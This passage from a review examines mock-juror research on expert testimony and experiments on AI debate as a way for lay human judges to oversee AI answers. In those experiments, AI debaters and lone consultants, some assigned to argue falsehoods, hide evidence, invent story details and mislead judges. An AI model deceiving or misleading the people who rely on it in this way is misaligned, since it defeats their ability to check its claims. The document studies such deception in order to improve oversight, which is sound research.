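An expert's experience has a similar influence. *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) reports three experiments funded by the US Department of Justice, with 904 mock jurors online and 876 in person. The in-person jurors watched a realistic 35- to 40-minute video of a trial that depended on a fingerprint or a bite mark, with law professors playing the lawyers. The experimenters varied the expert's experience, how certain the expert sounded, and whether anyone had scientifically tested the technique.

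In the first experiment, the expert's experience affected the perceived strength of the evidence more than anything else. Scientific testing had no overall effect on the people who watched the video, but *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), an article on the same research, reports that it had some effect in the online version, where participants read a two-page summary. The testing may have been easier to notice in a short text than in a long trial. Schweitzer considers the pattern troubling because there is no evidence that experienced forensic examiners are more accurate, and studies of other professions suggest that experience increases confidence more than accuracy.

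The expert's experience did not directly change verdicts in that experiment, but the expert's certainty did in the second one. An expert who said the defendant was definitely the source of the mark was more than three times as likely to get a guilty verdict as one who called it "consistent" with the defendant. Jurors were right to respond to that certainty if it reflected stronger evidence, but when two experts have the same evidence, responding to certainty rewards the one who exaggerates.

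Jurors' prior beliefs also affected how they responded when an expert admitted that a method could be wrong. When a bite-mark expert admitted this, jurors trusted the evidence less. When a fingerprint expert did, they found the evidence slightly more convincing, perhaps because they already trusted fingerprints and took the admission as a sign of honesty. In a brief filed with the New Jersey Supreme Court in December 2025, Quigley-McBride, Kukucka and colleagues argue that someone who thinks fingerprints are infallible will tend to discount even explicit evidence that an examiner was unreliable. Mitchell and Garrett's results suggest that this tendency has limits, since the replies in their study changed many votes in a fingerprint case.

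### Is a good explanation a better guide?

More recent experiments suggest that credentials matter less than the earlier ones implied. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three studies with 1,853 mock jurors, who read about a murder case involving DNA from a car door handle. The expert had either a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. Jurors thought the expert with the doctorate knew more, but this did not reliably affect their verdicts. How satisfying jurors found the explanation predicted verdicts in all three studies. In the first, each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale was associated with almost twice the odds of a guilty vote.

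This doesn't necessarily contradict Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, who also found that credentials mattered little when people could follow the testimony. But jurors gave their verdicts before rating the explanation, so some may have called it satisfying because they had just agreed with it. A satisfying explanation can also be wrong, since Gittings and colleagues define satisfaction as a personal impression that an explanation is good, whether or not experts in the field would agree. Goldman's warning about quick, smooth replies applies here too.

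People do use information about the quality of an expert's evidence when someone states it plainly. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, Younan and Martire (2021) ran two studies with 456 people, varying the testimony of a psychologist who predicted that a convicted murderer would be violent again. The better expert had interviewed the man for 15 hours, had a tested record of 90 to 94 percent accuracy, and had other specialists check the opinion. The worse expert had interviewed him for 30 minutes, had modified a standard test, and had never had the accuracy of earlier predictions measured. Participants found the worse expert less persuasive. They also found an arrogant expert less persuasive, by about the same amount whether the evidence was good or bad.

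The two versions differed in qualifications and experience as well as in method, so participants could have preferred the better expert without understanding risk assessment. Still, a lay judge can use a tested record of accuracy without knowing how the expert reached an opinion. Younan and Martire suggest that earlier experiments gave jurors so little information about quality that superficial cues had more influence than they would in a real trial. An opponent could help jurors by asking for the expert's record, although in many forensic fields nobody has measured accuracy well.

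### Experts who don't know who hired them

Another way to make expert testimony a better guide is to remove the expert's reason to take sides. The law professor Christopher Robertson proposed that a litigant ask an intermediary to choose a qualified expert, who would review the case without knowing which side requested the opinion. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested how jurors would respond by showing 275 people a video of a mock malpractice trial with two medical experts and varying whether one of them was blinded in this way.

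Jurors found a blinded expert more credible, whichever side the expert testified for. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the patient when testifying for the patient, and halved them when testifying for the doctor. The experimenters had written negligent care into the case, so a finding of negligence was correct, but only 46 percent of jurors found negligence when neither expert was blinded. Doubling the odds would raise that figure to about 63 percent, and halving them would lower it to about 30 percent. Blinding therefore made jurors more accurate when the blinded expert was right and less accurate when the expert was wrong.

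The experimenters assigned the blinded expert at random, so jurors could not benefit from any link between blinding and accuracy. In real cases, an expert who doesn't know who is paying has less reason to slant an opinion, so jurors would often be sensible to trust that expert more. But the benefit could disappear if litigants can hide opinions they dislike. Suppose each blinded expert has a 30 percent chance of wrongly favouring a negligent doctor, independently of the others. A doctor who consults three will get at least one favourable opinion 66 percent of the time, and jurors who hear only that opinion would need to know about the other two.

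### What mock trials leave out

Mock trials simplify the juror's task in ways that could affect the results. Many participants are students or online volunteers who read a short summary, and their verdicts have no real consequences. Real jurors may try harder, but they have to remember technical testimony from days earlier. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* points out that jurors get little or no chance to ask experts for clarification, so someone who misunderstands an early step may misunderstand everything that follows.

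Results from written transcripts may not carry over to a courtroom, because the form of presentation can also affect people's judgments. *Intimate partner rape*, a 2026 paper on a different kind of juror bias, cites evidence that people blame a victim less after watching a trial on video than after reading about it. Scientific testing influenced Schweitzer's online readers but not the people who watched the trial.

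In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. This mismatch may be partly reasonable, since an expert's evidence is only one part of a case and a juror can doubt a study but still think the defendant guilty. An experiment could therefore miss jurors' ability to recognize good science if it records only verdicts, or overstate how much that ability affects verdicts if it records only ratings of the expert.

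The largest gap is that most of these experiments tested only one challenge, written by the researchers. In real trials, lawyers and experts on both sides are trying to win, and they will criticize sound research if it hurts their side. Researchers could come closer to this by paying trial lawyers to attack both sound and flawed studies, with a bonus for every juror they persuade. If jurors then rejected more of the flawed studies without rejecting more of the sound ones, that would support the Supreme Court's prediction much better than results from challenges written by someone who already knew which study was flawed.

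## Do human judges get more answers right after reading AI debates?

In AI debate experiments, unlike most mock trials, both sides try to win. The researchers also know the right answer, so they can measure directly whether argument makes lay judges more accurate, and the first results were discouraging.

### Short debates about a story the judge could skim

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. To get examples for training AI systems to argue, they hired 14 experienced writers. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and each argument could include up to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for.

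The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story before answering. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the arguments as well. Judges with only the story did worst, but those who had the arguments did no better than those who had just the story and quotations. In a later survey, a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments.

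The two writers had not replied to each other, which might explain the failure. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), other writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers also kept only the better half of their judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw no arguments were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent, and abstained on the rest. Judges who read both rounds were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The result was similar under a new scoring rule that encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure.

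Careless writing probably wasn't the reason. Two people rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and they rated the arguments for right answers higher than those for wrong ones.

### Debates about a story the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but did not let the judge see the story. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could rely on them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

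Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

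The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. Debates began in February 2023, but Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy procedure only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. Practice would have favoured consultancy, since it came later, but the change in participants could have favoured either one.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78 percent of AI debates and 80 percent of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and it often repeated passages it had already used. It was also worse at misleading judges, which left a second debater with less to expose. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87 percent of the time if the consultant was GPT-4, compared with 60 percent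 if it was a person.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues used better AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions after three rounds of argument. They were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript.

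People who saw no arguments scored 60 percent, but they answered a different set of 24 questions, so the apparent gain of 28 points is approximate. The result for debate looks reliable, because Khan and colleagues had run smaller experiments with different prompts and settings, and accuracy after reading a debate was 86 to 92 percent in all of them.

### Why did the later debates work?

The successful experiments differed from the failed ones in several ways at once.

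| | Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could see of the story | All of it, for up to five minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Debaters | Hired writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 drafts |
| Rounds | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Right without arguments | 75% | Not measured | 60% |
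| Right after debate | 72% | 84% | 88% |

The most likely explanation is the information gap. Judges who can skim the story can get information that neither debater controls, and Parrish and colleagues' judges already did fairly well with it. Judges who cannot see the story depend on the debaters for everything they learn about it, so a debate can add far more. Michael and colleagues suspect that this dependence made their judges pay more attention to the arguments.

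This also means that much of the improvement over 60 percent may have come from learning what the story said, rather than from hearing two sides argue about it. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, only the quotations helped. Khan and colleagues later tested quotations and arguments separately with AI judges, who did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, which let the dishonest debater invent a different story. Nobody repeated this test with the human judges, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

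If debates do help judges, the opponent may help mainly by finding the right passage. When quotations are verified, debaters can hide evidence but cannot forge it, much as in Milgrom and Roberts's disclosure models. A lone consultant defending the wrong answer leaves out the passage that would settle the question, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to quote it. Judges' failure to get such evidence from the consultant contributed to 52 percent of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and 74 percent of those in Khan and colleagues'.

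The number of rounds seems to matter less. A second round did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two. Michael and colleagues argue that the possibility of another round is what matters, because a debater who may have to answer a rebuttal has less reason to risk a lie. In a quarter of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had given up that protection by stopping after one round.

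There is better evidence that the debaters' skill matters. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with two less persuasive models, human judges of the debates became less accurate. In the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest side had also often used its evidence badly, in 46 percent of cases in Michael and colleagues' study and 67 percent in Khan and colleagues'. A more skilful honest debater would presumably have won some of these debates. But greater skill would also help the dishonest side, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger system would find.

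### Judges with views of their own

Hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science fiction story, so Rahman and colleagues tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and recruited 68, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed whether claims about it were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two AI advisers (a debate) or one (a consultancy), and then answered again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and cited reference material that the researchers had supplied. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

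| Judges | Debate: right before → after | Consultancy: right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Both changes are fairly small, but the 10-point gap between the final scores is statistically significant.

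Rahman and colleagues report in their abstract that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, and that skeptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. Compared with their accuracy at the start, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. A calculation from Rahman and colleagues' counts shows that the groups differed in how consultancy changed their accuracy.

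| Judges right after consultancy | Adviser defended the true answer | Adviser defended the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 29% |
| Skeptical | 82% | 47% |
| All | 84% | 37% |

Mainstream judges were much easier for a lone adviser to mislead, possibly because they were readier to trust something that sounded like science. Debate looks especially good for this group because consultancy was especially bad. But chance could explain the difference between the groups once Rahman and colleagues accounted for each person judging several claims.

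The comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. In the experiment, the adviser defended the truth about half the time. Using the same figures, if judges responded the same way to an adviser who was right 70 percent of the time, about 70 percent of their final answers would be correct (0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37), the same as with debate. If the adviser was right more often than that, judges would do better than they did with debate. People might well trust a reliable adviser more, which would lower this threshold.

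The experiment is also a weaker test of mistaken beliefs than it seems. Skeptical judges began only about 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream ones, so their general views had not caused many extra errors on these claims. Someone can doubt official advice on vaccines and still judge a claim about cloth masks correctly. The debates and consultancies also may not have had the same judges. Participants completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that all 68 judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates.

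### Technical questions with no hidden text

Much recent work on debate, including that of Elasky and colleagues, uses AI models as judges. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments that also included human judges, with 507 participants across five conditions. In three conditions, 261 participants judged alone. The other two added discussion with people or AI models.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and the 3D printing of human organs. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific statements that followed from them. One general pair concerned whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. In one of its specific pairs, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the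 United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and then decided they were not viable.

Each judge first chose between the general statements. Carro and colleagues used this answer to balance the number of judges whose general beliefs were true with the number whose general beliefs were false. Each judge then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4o, played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words.

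The debaters had no hidden text or way to prove a quotation genuine, unlike those in the story experiments. Carro and colleagues also told participants not to look anything up. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side told the judge that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could only decide which side sounded more believable.

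| | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| – true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| – true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| – false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The overall gain from debate, 16.3 points, was still statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Most of the gain came from people with false general beliefs, who more than doubled their accuracy but were still wrong more often than right.

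### How much of the gain was real?

The judges started at 41.3 percent, so if they had all ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent. That rise is more than half of the observed gain. The final score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

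The false beliefs explain only part of the low initial accuracy. In the consultancy group, where two in five judges had a false general belief, initial accuracy was 51.3 percent. Judges with false beliefs did unusually badly on the first question in the debate group, scoring 20 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for those in the consultancy group. Some of that was probably chance, and a group that scores low by chance will usually do better the second time.

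But the switches don't look random. Of the 92 judges, 23 changed their answers, 19 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If judges had switched at random, about 9 or 10 of the 23 would have gone from right to wrong, because 38 judges started with the right answer. Chance would produce 4 or fewer about one time in seventy. The debate therefore seems to have moved judges towards the right answers, though probably by less than the 16-point figure suggests.

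In two of the other conditions, 232 more people read a debate and answered again on their own before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one condition and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. Pooling these people with the original 92 judges gives a better estimate of the debates' effect. Accuracy among all 324 rose about 10 points, from 48.5 percent, which is close to chance, to 58.6 percent. Of the 324, 58 corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

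### Was debate better than one adviser?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, because the change in accuracy was statistically significant for debate but not for consultancy. This does not establish that debate is better than consultancy, since one result can be just significant and another just short of it even when the two hardly differ. Establishing that requires comparing the two procedures directly.

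After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. Chance alone would produce a gap this large (8.9 percentage points) about one time in four. The consultancy group had more judges with true general beliefs, which should have helped it. Giving judges with true and false general beliefs equal weight widens the gap to 11 points, but that could still be due to chance.

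Debate compares better with consultancy when measured by the change in accuracy, which rose 16.3 points with debate and fell 2.5 with consultancy. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. But this measure favors debate because its readers started with low accuracy. When all 324 people who read debates are included, debate's advantage over consultancy could arise by chance about one time in ten, whether measured by final accuracy or by change.

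The results therefore favour debate, but not conclusively. If the true difference in final accuracy is about 9 points, an experiment would need roughly 500 judges in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The groups may also have differed in other ways. Judges earned an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, and better-paid judges may read more carefully.

Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment and in Rahman and colleagues', and a less certain one with Michael and colleagues' human debaters. In all three, the debaters could draw on source material, either a story or scientific references. Carro and colleagues' debaters had only their own assertions, and their judges were far less accurate than judges who could rely on verified quotations. This fits the theory of expert advice, in which competition helps much less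 when advocates can say anything. But the questions and judges also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the missing evidence mattered. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having specialists check them, so some of the judges' errors may reflect flaws in those statements.

### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

A debate would be more useful if it improved a judge's general understanding of a subject as well as their answer to one question. To test whether debates do this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

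Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because these judges finished almost level with those who answered the question they had read about. But the rise could easily be chance, and since the judges answered different questions before and after, the second may have been easier. The comparison between the two groups is also too imprecise to rule out a difference of 13 to 15 points in either direction.

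The design also made it unusually easy for learning to carry over from one question to another. Carro and colleagues required the debaters to base every argument on the general statement behind it, so the debate about American policy was also a debate about whether supersonic aircraft existed. Anyone convinced that they did could work out the answer to the question about the accident. In most fields, answering one question doesn't settle related questions so directly.

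### Are confident judges more accurate?

Judges who felt sure after a debate were right more often. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had judged alone with those of people who had not yet begun a discussion, and 61.3 percent were right. Among answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74 percent were right. Raising the cut-off to 85 added only one percentage point and left 27.6 percent of the answers. Khan and colleagues found a stronger pattern. About two-thirds of their verdicts had at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those were right.

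Some of the confident judges may have known the answer before they read anything, so these figures do not show that debate gave them good reason to be confident. Judges can also be overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' study, when judges of human debates reported being at least 95 percent sure, they were right only 88 percent of the time.

Judges' confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy after consultancy than after debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges became 16 points more confident on average after consultancy, compared with 10 after debate, although consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Reporting 50 percent confidence every time, which gives no information,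 would score 0.25. That is better than the judges did after consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after debate.

Judges' confidence before a debate also seems to affect whether they change their minds. Of the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5 percent of those with low confidence and 33.3 percent of those with high confidence. Carro and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. The model by Bidwell and colleagues would predict this pattern, since people who are less certain should give a debate more weight.

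## Do several judges do better than one?

In most AI debate experiments, one person reads the debate and gives a verdict, whereas a court may give the same kind of dispute to a jury. A group that votes can do better than a single judge because two sound judgments can outweigh a mistaken one. If the members talk, someone who has noticed a flaw in an argument can show it to the others. But talking can also make the vote less accurate, because mistakes that members copy from each other no longer cancel out.

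### How much can a vote add?

Suppose three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently. All three are right 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With seven such judges, the figure is 71 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the group grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem.

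By the same formula, a majority does worse than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If each of the three is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

A large group can also do worse than one judge, even when judges are right 60 percent of the time on average. Suppose judges are right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent of the time on the other half, where the false side has the more appealing argument. A majority vote of three judges would be right 62.4 percent of the time. A very large crowd would get every question in the first half right and every question in the second half wrong, so it would score 50 percent, compared with 60 percent for one judge.

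Judges of a debate all read the same arguments, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. This problem can be extreme with AI judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single AI judge was right 89.55 percent of the time and the best majority vote of three judges 89.61 percent, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

### When talking beats voting

Discussion has a large advantage when a right answer is hard to find but easy to explain. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and must say which to turn over to test a rule. Suppose each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is A and 7. Many people overlook the 7, but they can see why it matters once someone points out that a vowel behind it would break the rule.

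*Due deference to denialism* reports that about 10 percent of people solve the standard task alone and about 70 percent solve it after exchanging reasons. Voting would not help, since a majority of three people who are each right 10 percent of the time would be right less than 3 percent of the time.

Discussion can also improve numerical estimates. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone guessed alone, then groups of five had a minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions, and then everyone guessed alone again.

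The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. A second chance to think explains little of this improvement, because second guesses on questions the groups had not discussed were less than 3 percent better than first guesses.

Discussion brought the guesses within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. The crowd as a whole still benefited, because separate groups had no reason to share the same error. Averaging the second guesses of five people, each from a different group, beat the average first guess of the whole auditorium. The advantage came from combining several groups, since one or two group answers did no better than the average of five or ten independent guesses.

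What people talk about seems to matter too. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment with 125 groups of four in text chatrooms. Groups made smaller errors when they broke the problem into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a 100-storey building with 3.5 metres to a storey. That correlation was weak, but in a second experiment with 240 people, groups told to reason this way did better than groups told to combine their first guesses.

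Averaging several judges' answers helps less when they choose between two debaters than when they estimate a number, because overestimates can cancel out underestimates, while wrong votes for the same debater add up.

### What happens in a jury room?

Jurors choose between two sides, and they may have to agree on a verdict. After the mock trial about PCBs and cancer, Salerno and colleagues had the students deliberate in 32 juries of six. Half the juries had heard the cross-examination about the weak study's flaws.

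| Average rating | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Heard about the weak study's flaws** | | |
| Credibility of the strong expert (1 to 6) | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Credibility of the weak expert (1 to 6) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Confidence in the accurate verdict (1 to 22) | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| **Heard questions about the experts only** | | |
| Credibility of the strong expert | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Credibility of the weak expert | 4.9 | 4.4 |
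| Confidence in the accurate verdict | 15.3 | 16.5 |

Students who knew about the flaws became much better at telling the two experts apart after discussion. Salerno and colleagues conclude that discussion improved verdicts only in these juries, and that without the information about flaws, students less inclined to think hard became somewhat less accurate. The evidence for that decline was borderline. But average confidence in the accurate verdict rose by about the same amount in both halves of the experiment, so the difference in verdicts is less clear than the difference in how students rated the experts.

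Of the 32 juries, 13 agreed on the accurate verdict. About six ran out of time without agreeing, which leaves about 13 that agreed on a wrong one.

About 80 percent of what the students said about the experts concerned the research, and 14 percent concerned matters such as credentials and fees. Surprisingly, juries that spent a larger share of their discussion on credentials and similar matters were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. According to Salerno and colleagues, this happened because mentioning credentials made students who already favoured the strong expert more persuasive to the rest of the jury.

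The experimenters had matched the two experts' credentials, so talk about credentials was persuasive without being informative. It helped because jurors who were already right used it. Jurors who favoured the weak expert could have used it just as easily, although in this experiment they became less persuasive when they did. Across the 32 juries, the overall link between discussing credentials and accuracy was only just statistically significant.

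Studies of comprehension are more encouraging. Hans describes a mock-jury experiment on mitochondrial DNA evidence in which jurors with less formal education understood less at first and gained most from deliberating, though they also had the most room to improve. In recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, Shari Diamond and colleagues found that the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence, whereas a simple vote would have given every juror equal weight.

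But jurors can't share a fact that none of them has heard. Hans recounts an asbestos trial in which the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets progressively worse. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies from person to person. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. More jurors or a longer discussion would probably not have prevented this mistake, because all the jurors would have heard the same incomplete evidence.

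### Does discussion distort opinion?

Critics of group discussion worry that members will drift towards the same view, move to extremes, or defer to the most privileged members. Luskin and colleagues looked for all three in 21 deliberative polls, covering 372 small groups and 5,736 people. Each group discussed several issues, so the data contain 2,601 group-issue pairs.

They placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured each distortion separately:

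- **Homogenization** means that opinions within a group become less spread out. This happened in 59.5 percent of cases, but the standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013.
- **Polarization** means that a group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. This happened in 45.4 percent of cases. On average, groups moved slightly towards the middle.
- **Domination** means that a group's average moves towards the initial views of its male, better-educated or richer members. This happened in 45 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the kind of advantage.

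These changes are small. In a group of 20 with typical differences of opinion, two people at opposite ends would shrink the spread by slightly more than the average change if each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. The average participant's opinion still moved by about a fifth of the scale.

Luskin and colleagues credit the polls' design. Organizers form groups at random, provide balanced information, discourage public votes and never ask for agreement. A jury that must be unanimous lacks some of these protections, so the results may not apply to it. The study also measured policy opinions, which have no right answers. On a factual question, a group can avoid all three distortions and still be wrong, and a group that settles on the right answer will become more homogeneous.

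### Groups of people judging AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested both voting and discussion after AI debates about science and technology. To test voting, they took 216 people who had already judged debates individually and sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate.

The majority answer in groups of three judges was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. These were the largest gains of any procedure that Carro and colleagues tried with human judges. But they compare the same three judges before and after a debate, so they do not show how much better three judges are than one.

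Most of the improvement came from the debates. Of the 216 people, 43 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 15 switched the other way, a net gain of 13 percentage points. When individual judges are right about half the time, any change in their accuracy changes the accuracy of a three-person majority vote by about 1.5 times as much. A 13-point gain for individuals therefore becomes about 19.5 points for groups, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found.

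Voting itself probably helped much less. Among all 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 58.6 percent were right. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 62.8 percent of the time, close to the actual groups' 62.5 percent. Using three judges instead of one therefore seems to have added about 4 points. Weighting votes by confidence added less than 3 more points, or two groups out of 72.

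Voting also did not make groups reliable when most of their members began with a false general belief about the topic. In those groups, the majority was right 19.4 percent of the time before the debate and 41.7 percent after it. In groups where most members held a true general belief, the majority's accuracy rose from 66.7 to 83.3 percent.

Carro and colleagues tested discussion by putting 127 people into chatrooms of two to four participants, with a neutral coordinator, for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion. Six people corrected a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

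Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which means three more people answered correctly, a gain that could easily be chance.

Discussion may have failed here because the participants had all read the same short debate on an unfamiliar subject, so they had little to teach one another. Someone who merely found one debater more convincing also couldn't show the others that their answer was right, as a person who solves the Wason task can.

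### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, prompting some to hold a true general belief and others a false one. True and false beliefs were almost equally common on each panel, so accuracy stayed near 50 percent when every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Other panels drew on five models and gave each judge an invented demographic background.

| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
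|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 judges, mixed models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only the changes in the top and bottom rows were statistically significant. Part of the fall under forced agreement may be because 4.1 percent of panels failed to agree, and Carro and colleagues counted those panels as wrong. Voting without discussion did somewhat better than forced agreement, at 53.8 percent for three copies of one model.

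The judges tended to follow the majority. On three-judge panels of identical models, 25 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. On the seven-judge mixed panels, though, 28 percent of minority judges who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 11 percent of those who were right. This suggests that judges on the mixed panels responded more to the merits. But these judges differed in both model and invented background, so the experiment can't show which difference helped.

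Results from other AI panels also depend on which jurors are on them. On five of the six panels in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), moderated discussion among the AI jurors gave better overall scores than pooling everything they had found independently. On the sixth, discussion removed too many correct findings.

### When to vote and when to talk

A rough rule from a formal model in *Voting, deliberation and truth* fits much of this evidence. If the members of a group are similar and reliable, discussion has no advantage over a majority vote, and it does worse if they misjudge one another's reliability. If most members would get the question wrong, a majority vote is bound to fail, but discussion can still reach the right answer.

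So a vote works well when judges are usually right and make different mistakes. Discussion is worth the risk when some members probably know something they can show the others, such as a flaw in a study or a step in a calculation. But when nobody can check the answer, the group may not know which of these situations it is in.

A group can judge independently and still discuss the case if its members write down their answers before they talk and vote privately afterwards. The first answers record any independent disagreement, and comparing them with the later votes shows whether the discussion changed minds or only raised confidence. Using several separate groups limits how far one persuasive mistake can spread. Requiring the judges to agree seems the riskiest choice when the goal is accuracy, though the direct evidence for this comes from AI judges.

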